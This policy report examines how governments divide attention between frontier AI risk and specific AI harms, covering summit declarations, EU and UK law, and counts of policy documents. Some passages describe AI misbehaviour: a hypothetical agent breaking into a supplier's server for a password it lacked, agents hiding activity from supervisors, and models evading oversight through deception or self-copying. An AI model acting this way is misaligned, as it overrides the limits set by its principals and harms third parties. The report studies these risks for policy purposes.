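# How governments divide their attention between advanced AI risk and specific AI harms

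## The two kinds of AI risk and the signs of serious government engagement

Government policy on the dangers of AI falls into two broad kinds. Policy on advanced AI risk concerns what frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, might do or help someone do, whatever product it is used in. The worst outcomes include mass casualties and a loss of human control. Policy on specific AI harms concerns identifiable damage, usually to a particular victim, such as bank fraud using a cloned voice, a hiring tool that marks down women, or an AI-generated sexual image of a child. Most governments with an AI policy now do some of both. Official attention to frontier AI grew sharply in November 2023, when the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments have since set up institutes, passed statutes, and issued guidance and many declarations. Announcing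 concern is easy, though, and outsiders often struggle to tell whether a government has done more than that.

Section 72 of the United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* created an offence of making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", which is a program, file or online service made or adapted to produce sexual abuse images of children. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The images were already illegal. But according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), offenders were taking off-the-shelf models, training them further on abuse imagery or on the likeness of one particular child, and selling the tuned models, which no law covered. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, identified 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

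The European counterpart is *Article 55* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that others can build into many products. Since 2 August 2025, these companies have had to test any model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The tests are model evaluations, or structured trials of what a model can do and how it behaves, and they include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Companies must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

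A prosecutor who brings a case under the British offence knows what to prove and whom to accuse, and ministers promised in the factsheet that the offence would not criminalise AI developers. The European duty does fall on developers, and it applies before anyone has been harmed and regardless of how customers use the model. Because the duty is so broad, someone has to work out in advance which dangers to look for.

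### Misuse, accident and loss of control

In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, as when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice or a car fails to detect a cyclist. In a loss of control, AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop them. No human intends this harm either, so experts often group it with accidents. One example is the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence for policymakers. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, by the sustainable-development institute IISD, the survey lists loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability, and lists cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use.

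Loss of control is awkward to classify as a reliability defect, because a system can cause harm by succeeding as well as by failing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats this distinction separately from whether anyone intended the harm. A chatbot that invents a court case has failed at something people want, while an agent that hides its activity from its supervisors has succeeded at something they do not want. Chin pairs failure with work on trustworthy systems, and competence with tests of capability. A government that treats loss of control as just another reliability defect will probably neglect the capability tests it also needs.

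Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call the underlying problem misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with what people intended even though everyone involved meant well. They list self-improvement as one way it could get worse. In the strong form, recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement, and these systems could become too capable for people to understand or control.

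Terms for the scale of AI risk are also used inconsistently. In the International AI Safety Report, "systemic risks" are broad social harms that follow from widespread use, according to the law blog Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* gives labour-market risk as an example. In EU law, the same phrase refers to risks from the capabilities of particular models. "Catastrophic" is defined even more loosely, so a minister's promise to prevent catastrophe means little unless it comes with a numerical threshold. Chin's definition mentions several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, while Grey and Segerie set the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people.

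Computer crime is both a specific harm and an advanced AI risk. Police already deal with cyberattacks every day, and Chin counts cyber offence among six catastrophic risks, noting that frontier companies typically test their models for it. To break into a computer system, a model has to read unfamiliar code, form a plan, notice when a step fails and try another route. A good programmer needs the same skills, so a jump in hacking ability is also evidence of a jump in general ability. Grey and Segerie connect coding ability to loss of control, because a system that writes better code might also write code to replicate itself. A police cyber unit and a researcher who worries about runaway AI may therefore want the results of the same test for different reasons.

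The EU's ban on AI-generated abuse imagery targets a specific harm, but it also gives companies a reason to test general models. In July 2026 EU legislators amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate child abuse material, or intimate images of people who have not consented, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban starts on 2 December 2026. It binds a provider only where such output is the system's intended purpose or a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, according to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The company behind an ordinary image model can hardly know whether its product meets that description without trying to make it produce such images.

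### Three ways to draw the scope of a policy

Lawmakers can define what a policy covers by how a system is used, the type of threat, or the model's capability. The choice matters a great deal, as a hypothetical case shows. A company assigns an AI agent, a system that plans and uses software tools to carry out tasks, to clean up its customer database. The agent lacks a password it needs. Without being told to, it finds a flaw in a supplier's server, breaks in and copies the password.

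Rules by use start from what a product is for. They work well for hiring, lending, medical devices and abuse imagery, where regulators know who the victims are and often have decades of law to build on, and they apply to a small, cheap model as readily as to a large one. But nobody lists database cleaning as a dangerous use. The EU imagery ban shows how far drafters can stretch this approach, yet a similarly worded clause would probably still not cover the break-in. The break-in was not the product's purpose, and if it happens once in several thousand runs, a lawyer could fairly argue that it was neither foreseeable nor reproducible. The British image-generator offence has a similar limit, because it covers things that someone has "made or adapted" for the crime.

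Security officials tend to prefer defining scope by type of threat. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described the new focus as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Scholars call this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a security threat and so changing who handles it and which measures seem justified. A list of threats can cover both rare, terrible events and common crimes. The break-in in the database case is a cyberattack, but it doesn't fit the threat that Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, described. He spoke of protecting citizens from "those who would look to use AI" against them, and there is no such person in that case. Chin observes that "threat modelling" implies a threat actor,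 while some AI risks have no clear one. The measures Chin lists against intentional harm include checking customers' identity and detecting malicious users, but these would find nothing wrong with a database manager who has a clean record.

The remaining option attaches duties to a model because of what it can do, whatever its use. Only this approach gives officials a reason to examine the agent's underlying model before the break-in and check whether it can find flaws in servers and tends to work around obstacles that people put in its way. But a model just below the threshold may do the same damage once a customer gives it good tools and broad permissions, and a laboratory test may never reproduce the missing password. Rules based on capability alone would also miss the tuned image generators, and with them the 3,443 videos, because offenders make these generators from off-the-shelf models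 that need not be anywhere near the frontier.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits provide the longest series of joint government statements on frontier risk. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with narrow systems that have dangerous capabilities. They warned of intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". A separate paragraph covered fairness, privacy and bias. The countries made mild commitments to build shared evidence, develop risk-based national policies and meet again.

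Six months later, in Seoul, the language became more exact. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration that put innovation and inclusivity beside safety. Ministers from 27 countries, not including China, and the EU issued a longer and more detailed statement, which the Australian government reproduces with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). As examples of "severe risks", the ministers gave a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe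 AI risks* led with that promise.

The Paris statement of February 2025 neither sets nor proposes thresholds. In it, the participants commended the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and pledged to keep addressing one named risk, the risk to "information integrity" (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Most of the rest concerns access to AI, energy use, jobs and development. China signed, but the United Kingdom and the United States are not on the list of signatories.

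The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 dropped frontier risk. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not mention frontier AI, misuse, catastrophe or loss of control, or use the word "risk", though "voluntary" appears ten times. It comes closest to the concerns of Bletchley in a remark that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that it contained no concrete commitments. The word "frontier" does appear in the title of two separate voluntary undertakings made in New Delhi, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration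 on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes. The next summit will be held in Geneva in June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

The number of endorsers rose from 29 to 92 while the content on frontier risk fell to nothing. Governments may have lost interest in addressing that risk through summit diplomacy, but declarations are weak evidence about what any one government is doing at home, because they record only what a group of states could agree to publish. A text that Iran, Russia, the United States and Liechtenstein can all endorse was bound to contain little, and each host pushed its own priorities. Governments could also address frontier risk outside the summits. Three days after the Paris summit closed, the British government, which had not signed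 the summit's declaration, announced that its renamed institute would concentrate on the most serious risks from AI.

### Six signs of substantive engagement

Better evidence has to come from law, money and conduct. The six signs below are this report's own list, and no official body uses it as a standard:

1. Officials have named the hazard and defined it.
2. A threshold triggers duties.
3. The state has legal powers to gain access, to demand information and to stop a model or a release.
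4. It has a budget, staff and access to the models.
5. It has acted at some cost.
6. The arrangement survives a change of government or a company's refusal.

The list draws partly on the study of policy instruments. Christopher Hood's *The Tools of Government* (1983) divides a state's resources into its position in information networks, its legal authority, its money and its organisation, meaning people, buildings and equipment. A summit declaration uses little besides the first. A government that also commits authority, money and people to a problem gives up resources it could have used elsewhere.

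Defining the hazard comes first because officials cannot test for or legislate against a danger they have not described. Chin treats a model's dangerous capability as the hazard, meaning the potential source of harm, and distinguishes it from the event and the consequence. The Seoul ministers did something similar when they wrote about evading oversight, and their wording would give a testing team a starting point. But a definition is also the easiest of the six signs to fake. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the founding paper on what economists call cheap talk, models an informed party that can send any message without penalty, and finds that its messages carry less information the more its interests differ from the listener's. Governments that want to look responsible to voters and welcoming to investors have reasons to publish AI strategies whether or not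 they intend to act on them.

When there is a threshold, as under Article 55, the duty begins once a model crosses it. Without one, officials have to decide each time whether a model is worrying enough to justify a quarrel with its developer, and they will usually have a reason to wait. Governments can easily fail to get from identifying a hazard to setting a threshold. The ministers who made the Seoul promise had a definition, a plan and a date, but the next summit's statement left the matter out. Even a threshold in law can mislead if legislators set it where no model will reach it, or if it rests on a measure that stops tracking danger as the technology changes.

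A government without legal powers depends on the goodwill of the companies it is meant to check. It also needs legal exemptions for people who study dangerous tools, as the British image-generator offence shows. Parliament made the tools illegal to possess, so it had to write defences for the regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies. The Act also lets ministers permit other organisations to hold such tools for testing. Without these clauses, people studying the danger would have been committing the offence. Powers can, however, look stronger on paper than they are. Section 72 was not in force when the Act received Royal Assent and needed a later commencement date. Under Article 55, the provider performs the evaluation, so a regulator who lacks the skill or the will to check the results may end up with little more than a file of documents.

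Research on state capacity bears most directly on budget and staff. In *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished a state's power to make decisions without consulting society from its "infrastructural power" to carry decisions out. *Implementation* (1973), by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, describes a failure to carry decisions out. A federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, had money and broad agreement but produced far fewer jobs than planned, because so many separate offices had to clear each step. A government's headline budget doesn't show whether it has the scarce resources for frontier AI, which are people who can evaluate a model and permission to access it, ideally before release.

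Secrecy distorts this sign more than the others. The 2025 announcement lists the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory among AISI's partners, and such bodies publish only part of what they do. A country with a large classified programme can therefore appear less active than one with a small institute that publishes often. Outsiders can't fully correct for this, but they can look for traces, such as job advertisements, joint publications or the legal defence for intelligence officers in the image-generator offence. They should be slow to treat a lack of public information as proof of neglect.

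Governments best show that they are serious about AI risk through actions that require some sacrifice. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that a signal separates the sincere from the insincere when the insincere find it harder to send. In AI policy, the relevant actions are delaying a release, fining a favoured company, or keeping a testing programme through a round of spending cuts. Such actions are rare, and their absence is hard to interpret, because a regulator who never intervenes may be timid or may have had no cause. Mixed motives also make a government's seriousness harder to judge. In the press release that sharpened AISI's focus, ministers also announced an agreement with Anthropic, a frontier developer, on using AI in public services and growing the economy. Both aims may be sensible, but a government that courts a company for growth has something to lose when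 its testers find a problem.

Durability matters because politicians design agencies with the next election in mind. Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that political winners expect their opponents to hold office eventually, so they try to fix their gains in statute and procedure. An institute that exists by ministerial decision lacks that protection, and voluntary access to a company's models is untested until a company refuses it. AISI has shown some durability, since a Conservative government set it up and a Labour government kept it.

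The six signs are much easier to satisfy for specific harms. Abuse imagery had statutory definitions, police units, courts and a charity that counts the files long before image models arrived, so Parliament could extend the existing law to AI with a few pages of amendments. A government that wants to deal with loss of control has to build most of the equivalent laws and institutions from nothing. A count of laws or prosecutions will therefore be higher for specific harms even in a country whose officials worry more about advanced AI risk. The count also cannot settle experts' disagreement about which of the two deserves priority.

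Mandates can also mislead, because a narrow one can hide broad work. The British press release said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and it did not mention loss of control. Yet Kyle said in the same document that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been its focus from the start. The new name and the list of crimes don't show whether the staff had dropped their research on loss of control or were continuing it under another heading. A reader would have to check the institute's tests and publications to find out.

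## What counts of policy documents show about government priorities

Checking one institute's tests and publications takes days, and there are nearly two hundred governments. Researchers have tried a faster method: they collect policy documents, decide which risks each one covers, and count. The largest count is a joint project of the AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 950 documents, and an update that CSET announced under the same title in 2026 took the total past 1,000. These counts are decent evidence of which dangers officials write about, but much weaker evidence of what governments do.

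### How the AGORA mapping works

The documents come from CSET's AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA). According to its founding paper, *Introducing AGORA*, the archive held several hundred documents when it opened in July 2024, with especially thorough coverage of US federal law. Its curators collect laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that directly address AI, and usually leave out general laws that also apply to it. For example, they would normally exclude a general fraud statute but could include a bill on AI-assisted fraud, even if it never passes.

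MIT's researchers sort the documents by a taxonomy of 24 risks. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could lead to mass harm, such as designing weapons, hacking, deceiving people, developing AI or self-proliferation. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" is the taxonomy's version of misalignment. A separate category covers people who use AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and fraud and discrimination also have categories. None of the 24 matches loss of control exactly. A document on that subject could be filed under dangerous capabilities, misaligned goals, or "loss of human agency and autonomy", which also includes people delegating key decisions to AI systems. The categories are based on the kind of harm and not its size, so a bill about minor malware counts the same as a bill about attacks on the power grid.

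*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) scores each document from 1 to 3 on every risk. A document scores 1 if it doesn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 ("good coverage") if it describes measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. The rubric rewards detail, so a long voluntary guide can earn a 3 as easily as a statute.

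According to CSET, the team compared five large language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to classify the rest of the roughly one thousand documents. Six documents is a very small test, particularly for rare subjects. Based on the model's classifications, about one in eighteen documents in the US federal part of the archive touches on misaligned goals. If the team had drawn its six test documents at random from that part, there would have been only about a 29% chance of including at least one on that subject.

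Small error rates also matter more for rare subjects. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of the roughly 650 documents that have nothing to do with misaligned goals, it would produce 13 false hits, about a third of the 38 documents it counted as covering the subject. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way, and for now it relies on spot-checks.

### Which risks the documents cover

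Across the whole archive, documents most often cover security flaws in AI systems, followed by governance failure, unreliable performance, privacy and lack of transparency. Hardly any deal with AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, or concentration of power. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the leading subjects may get more coverage because they are more mature, with legal and technical tools already available.

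Governance failure should probably not count among the top-ranked risks. The category is meant for discussion of how oversight might fail or fall behind the technology. In a note to its *AI Governance Map*, the MIT group warns that the language model applied the term too inaccurately for the category's high rank to be usable. The model seems to have counted ordinary discussion of governance, which appears in nearly every document in an archive of governance documents. Hung and colleagues, who use the same classifications, still list governance failure among the four most widely covered risks, and more documents in their study cover it in detail than any other category.

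Their paper gives exact figures for 684 US federal documents, enacted and proposed, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Of these, 123 (18%) mention dangerous capabilities, and 40 describe measures in detail. Only 38 (under 6%) mention misaligned goals, 10 of them in detail. For comparison, 87 mention unfair discrimination, 37 of them in detail, and 332 mention the security of AI systems themselves, 73 of them in detail.

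American federal texts mention dangerous capabilities more often than discrimination, so officials aren't writing only about familiar harms. Misaligned goals come up much less often, which suggests that federal drafters think of powerful AI mainly as something people could misuse or attack. These counts aren't conclusive, because the dangerous-capabilities category is broad enough to include a bill that addresses only hacking.

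The counts for cyberattacks and fraud may be swapped. Hung and colleagues count 112 documents under "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", 48 of them detailed, and 160 under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", 62 of them detailed. But in the paper's appendix, each of these two categories has the other's description. This may be only a layout error in the table, in which case the counts are unaffected. If the language model worked from the swapped descriptions, the 160 documents are about cyberattacks and weapons, and the 112 are about fraud. One weak sign that it did is that only 20% of the documents counted under fraud mention the finance and insurance sector, not much more than the 14% of all 684 documents that do. Documents about scams would probably mention banks more often.

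The documents also differ in importance. The corpus includes a section of a flood-forecasting act that sets up a hydrology fellowship at the National Weather Service and lists AI as a possible research priority. Counting documents gives this section the same weight as a major executive order.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the wider archive as mostly American, in English, federal and "government proposed". That last phrase could mean bills that have not passed or any texts that governments put forward. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a Substack post by learnbydoingwithsteven, gives a second-hand summary of the April 2026 update. It says most of the archive counts as hard law, but only 44% of those documents are in force, while 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals. If those figures are right, more than half of the "hard law" is not in force. A member of Congress can quickly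 introduce a bill on advanced AI risk, and the bill will still be counted years after it fails.

### Whether federal attention follows vulnerability

Hung and colleagues also asked whether US federal documents concentrate on the sectors that AI threatens most. They compared expert ratings of how vulnerable 14 sectors are to each of the 24 risks with how often documents about that risk mention each sector.

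For each pair of a sector and a risk, they rescale the experts' rating *v*, which runs from 1 to 5, so that it runs from 0 to 1. They then subtract *s*, the share of documents on the risk that mention the sector:

gap = (*v* − 1)/4 − *s*

Finance has a median rating of 5 for fraud, and a fifth of the documents filed under fraud mention finance, so the gap is roughly 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. Each sector's score is the square root of the average of its 24 squared gaps, which gives large gaps extra weight. A second version of the score replaces *s* with √(*s* × *d*), where *d* rises with the proportion of those documents that discuss the sector in detail. This lowers the measured coverage of sectors that many documents mention but few discuss in detail.

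Finance has the largest gap on the first score, and finance and health care have the largest gaps on the second. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 documents mention it, compared with 415 that mention national security.

These results are easy to overinterpret. A gap of zero for an extremely vulnerable sector would require every document on a risk to mention that sector, which wouldn't be a sensible goal for a legislature. The paper acknowledges this and uses the scores only to rank sectors against each other. Banks and hospitals also work under dense general regulation that AGORA excludes by design, so the gap may partly reflect that bank supervisors didn't need a new AI law. The gap for national security may also look too large, because some relevant documents may be classified and so missing from the archive.

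For each risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it discuss it in detail. Hung and colleagues raise the possibility of "symbolic governance", in which officials acknowledge a risk without adopting enforceable measures, but they note that the length and detail of a text can't establish this. For example, a one-line clause giving a regulator the power to stop a product would count as a brief mention even though it is enforceable.

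### Other collections, other rankings

Researchers who start from different documents get quite different pictures, and usually for reasons that have little to do with governments' priorities.

An early attempt, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, covered eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 company policies. The researchers read every line themselves because they feared language models would invent results, and they extracted 314 distinct risks. They chose government policies with at least some binding restrictions, so their sample has more legal force than AGORA's. From companies, however, they collected rules about what customers may do, and deliberately excluded the frameworks developers use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Frontier companies write most about biological weapons and cyber capability in those frameworks.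 A taxonomy built this way will cover harassment, malware and unlicensed legal advice more fully than what a model might do by itself.

The same paper warns against treating more coverage as better, because some of the Chinese entries, such as "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity", amount to censorship. A government that bans more kinds of speech will look more attentive to AI risk in such a count.

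In *How countries write their AI futures*, an article for LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers scored one national strategy from each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then grouped countries with similar profiles. The groups did not match the familiar division into American, European and Chinese models. The United States shares a group with Bangladesh and Brazil, Germany with Saudi Arabia, and China with India and Japan.

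None of the eight themes in Antoine and Chalmers's study is safety or security, so two countries could appear side by side on its map even if one had written ten pages on loss of control and the other none. The study is more helpful in showing that a country's position can depend on which document researchers choose. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan for the United States, and they say that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on the map. Both texts are official, and they were published less than a year and a half apart.

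In *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, Covi Franklin tried to account for legal force when scoring 21 instruments, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and several companies' safety frameworks, on 29 risks. An instrument gets 0 if it doesn't mention a risk, 1 if it only mentions it, 2 if it contains specific provisions, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body back them. The average score across all 609 instrument-risk pairs was 0.64. When he grouped the risks into eight domains, only 2% of the results reached 3, and nearly all of those came from two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

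The method would produce a low average even if governments managed AI risks well. A law like Britain's ban on abuse-image generators, which attaches prison terms to one narrow offence, could score 3 on a single risk and 0 on the other 28, for an average of 0.10. A declaration that named all 29 risks in its preamble and did nothing about any of them would average 1.0.

Franklin's ranking is also nearly the reverse of what the AGORA figures suggest. Alignment and control is his best-covered domain, at 1.04, and economic risks come last, at 0.30. Much of this is due to his sample, which he chose partly for relevance to frontier AI and which includes company frameworks that cover little else. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, averages 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the AI Act. The Act scores only 0.5 on security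 and conflict. Franklin scored what each text requires, not what it implies, so a broad duty such as the Act's Article 55, which makes companies assess systemic risks, may score lower than a policy that discusses each danger by name.

The scores are also one person's judgement, although Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind them and invited corrections. But he is probably right that enforcement is scarce, because it is easier to check whether a text is backed by audits or penalties than whether a risk has had enough attention.

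### What experts fear compared with what officials write

Judging whether governments write too little about a risk requires some idea of how much attention it deserves. The expert ratings in the federal study come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts that MIT researchers and colleagues ran in late 2025. The experts came from 37 countries, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*. The survey ran for three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. They rated the same 24 risks that the AGORA project uses, so the two sets of results can be compared.

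For each risk in their own area of expertise, the panellists spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In a "business as usual" scenario, where governments and companies continue their present practices and add no new ones, three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and competitive dynamics (roughly, a race between developers or states). Power centralisation followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. The order of these five means very little because their scores differ by at most 0.05.

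The probabilities of catastrophe differ more. The table lists them beside the document counts from Hung and colleagues. The two figures for cyberattacks and weapons reflect the crossed descriptions. The probability for misaligned goals is the sum of two rounded numbers in the survey.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it (of 684) | Documents with detailed measures | Experts' average probability of catastrophe by 2030 |
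|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 21.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 | 18.0% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | about 17% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 16.6% |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 | 12.8% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. In a second scenario, where governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps, the chance falls to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 9% for misaligned goals, but every risk still has at least a 5% chance.

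There are several reasons to treat these startling numbers with caution. Saeri and colleagues rule out combining the probabilities as if the risks were independent, which would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely if 18 risks each had a 10% chance. The outcomes are probably correlated, and some of the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, fits both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The threshold also covers very different events, since a $100 billion loss is a bad year for cybercrime or a sharp market fall, while a million deaths would be among the worst disasters of the century. An expert thinking of money could reasonably give a much higher probability than one thinking of deaths. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

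The panel didn't agree on what mattered most, either. When asked to choose their top three concerns from the whole list, only 26.8% of the experts picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. The "pragmatic" scenario didn't specify any measures, so the experts may have pictured different ones, ranging from a testing regime to a leaflet. The averages summarise the experts' beliefs, which nobody can yet check against how often such disasters happen.

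Even with those cautions, the comparison shows a mismatch too large for a few classification errors to explain. Experts rank power centralisation near the top, but only one of the 684 federal documents deals with it in detail. This gives researchers good reason to look for other laws that might cover the same ground, such as competition law, which has dealt with concentrated economic power for more than a century without mentioning AI.

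The mismatch does not prove neglect, because officials may rely on general law or on secret powers and programmes, and one strong statute can do more than many resolutions. The experts were also looking ahead to 2030, while many of the documents date from 2020 to 2022, before most legislators had used a chatbot. The experts could also be wrong about the danger. And a government can't judge from severity alone where more work would help most, because some grave risks are hard for one country to reduce and some smaller ones have cheap remedies.

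A close match between the bills introduced and the experts' rankings would prove just as little about government priorities, because legislators could introduce bills in proportion to those rankings and pass none of them.

### Equal counts and unequal force

Two hypothetical governments, Norland and Sarland, have each issued ten documents on AI. In both countries, four of the ten mention dangerous capabilities, and two of those four go into detail. By the measures used for the US federal documents, both governments have a breadth of coverage of 40% and a depth of 50%.

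Norland's two detailed texts are a voluntary code, with several pages on how to test a model for knowledge of nerve agents, and a bill that lapsed at the last election. Its two brief mentions are in a national strategy and a summit declaration. Sarland's two detailed texts are an act that requires developers to run such tests before release and lets a regulator block a model, and a regulation that sets deadlines for reporting the results. Its two brief mentions are in an order that gives the regulator access to unreleased models and a budget line that pays for forty testers.

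A company operating in both countries announces a new model, and its staff are rumoured to have found that it could help a novice make a nerve agent. The company declines to comment. Norland's officials can only write to ask for the test results, while Sarland's regulator can demand them and delay the release until it receives them.

Franklin's rubric would capture part of this difference. Norland's code would score 2 on the risk, and Sarland's act would score 3 because it has penalties and an oversight body. But one point understates the difference between a letter and a ban, and averaging would hide even that point once Norland published a few more declarations.

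Suppose, too, that Sarland never fills the forty posts because the companies pay three times as much. Its score would stay the same under all of these methods, because its texts haven't changed. The regulator can still demand the test results but has nobody who can tell whether the tests were any good. Norland might have a developer that honours the voluntary code and tests thoroughly, and could end up with the safer models. To find that out, a researcher would have to look beyond the documents and ask who works at the regulator, which models they have examined and what happened when they found a problem.

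## The United Kingdom: an institute renamed for security, then warning of loss of control

Britain's institute is the oldest state body that tests frontier models, so we can compare three years of its work with what ministers have said about it. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce that had started earlier that year with £100 million. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), says its main job was to test new models for potentially harmful capabilities before and after release. Sunak said the institute would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

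### What the new name added and removed

When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he gave it a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was how abusers use AI to make sexual images of children, according to the UK government. Kyle also removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that his department was handling bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

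Kyle's letter is more informative about advanced AI risk than his press release. Citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, he told Onwurah that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of such risks, but that the country could not ignore them. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, made it clearer that loss of control was still part of its remit. He said AISI still took seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems", according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for a system that can match people at most intellectual work.)

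In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) claimed that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with what Sunak said in 2023, but it fits the institute's tests better. AISI had done some early work on bias, but its first full set of test results, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomous agents, and how easily users could get past a model's safeguards. Kyle seems to have cut only a small part of the institute's work, though a larger part of what Sunak had promised.

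Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the loss of bias as a focus. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and said it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan to address such harms. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, by contrast, argued that the institute was refocusing on catastrophic risk by dropping subjects that had made AI safety politically divisive, and that ministers mostly wanted to please the new Trump administration. It also cited Politico's finding that AISI's website no longer gave "societal impacts" or "public accountability" as reasons for evaluating models. Those edits support Birtwistle's complaint, but they are not evidence about research on loss of control.

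### The research after the renaming

AISI's research agenda, published in May 2025, covered cyber misuse, dual-use science (mostly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, human influence, safeguards, control, and alignment. According to The Independent, the institute's work before the renaming had covered crime and security, wider societal impacts, the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and the effectiveness of safety measures. All four remain in the agenda in some form. The agenda adds a separate heading for criminal misuse but has none for fairness.

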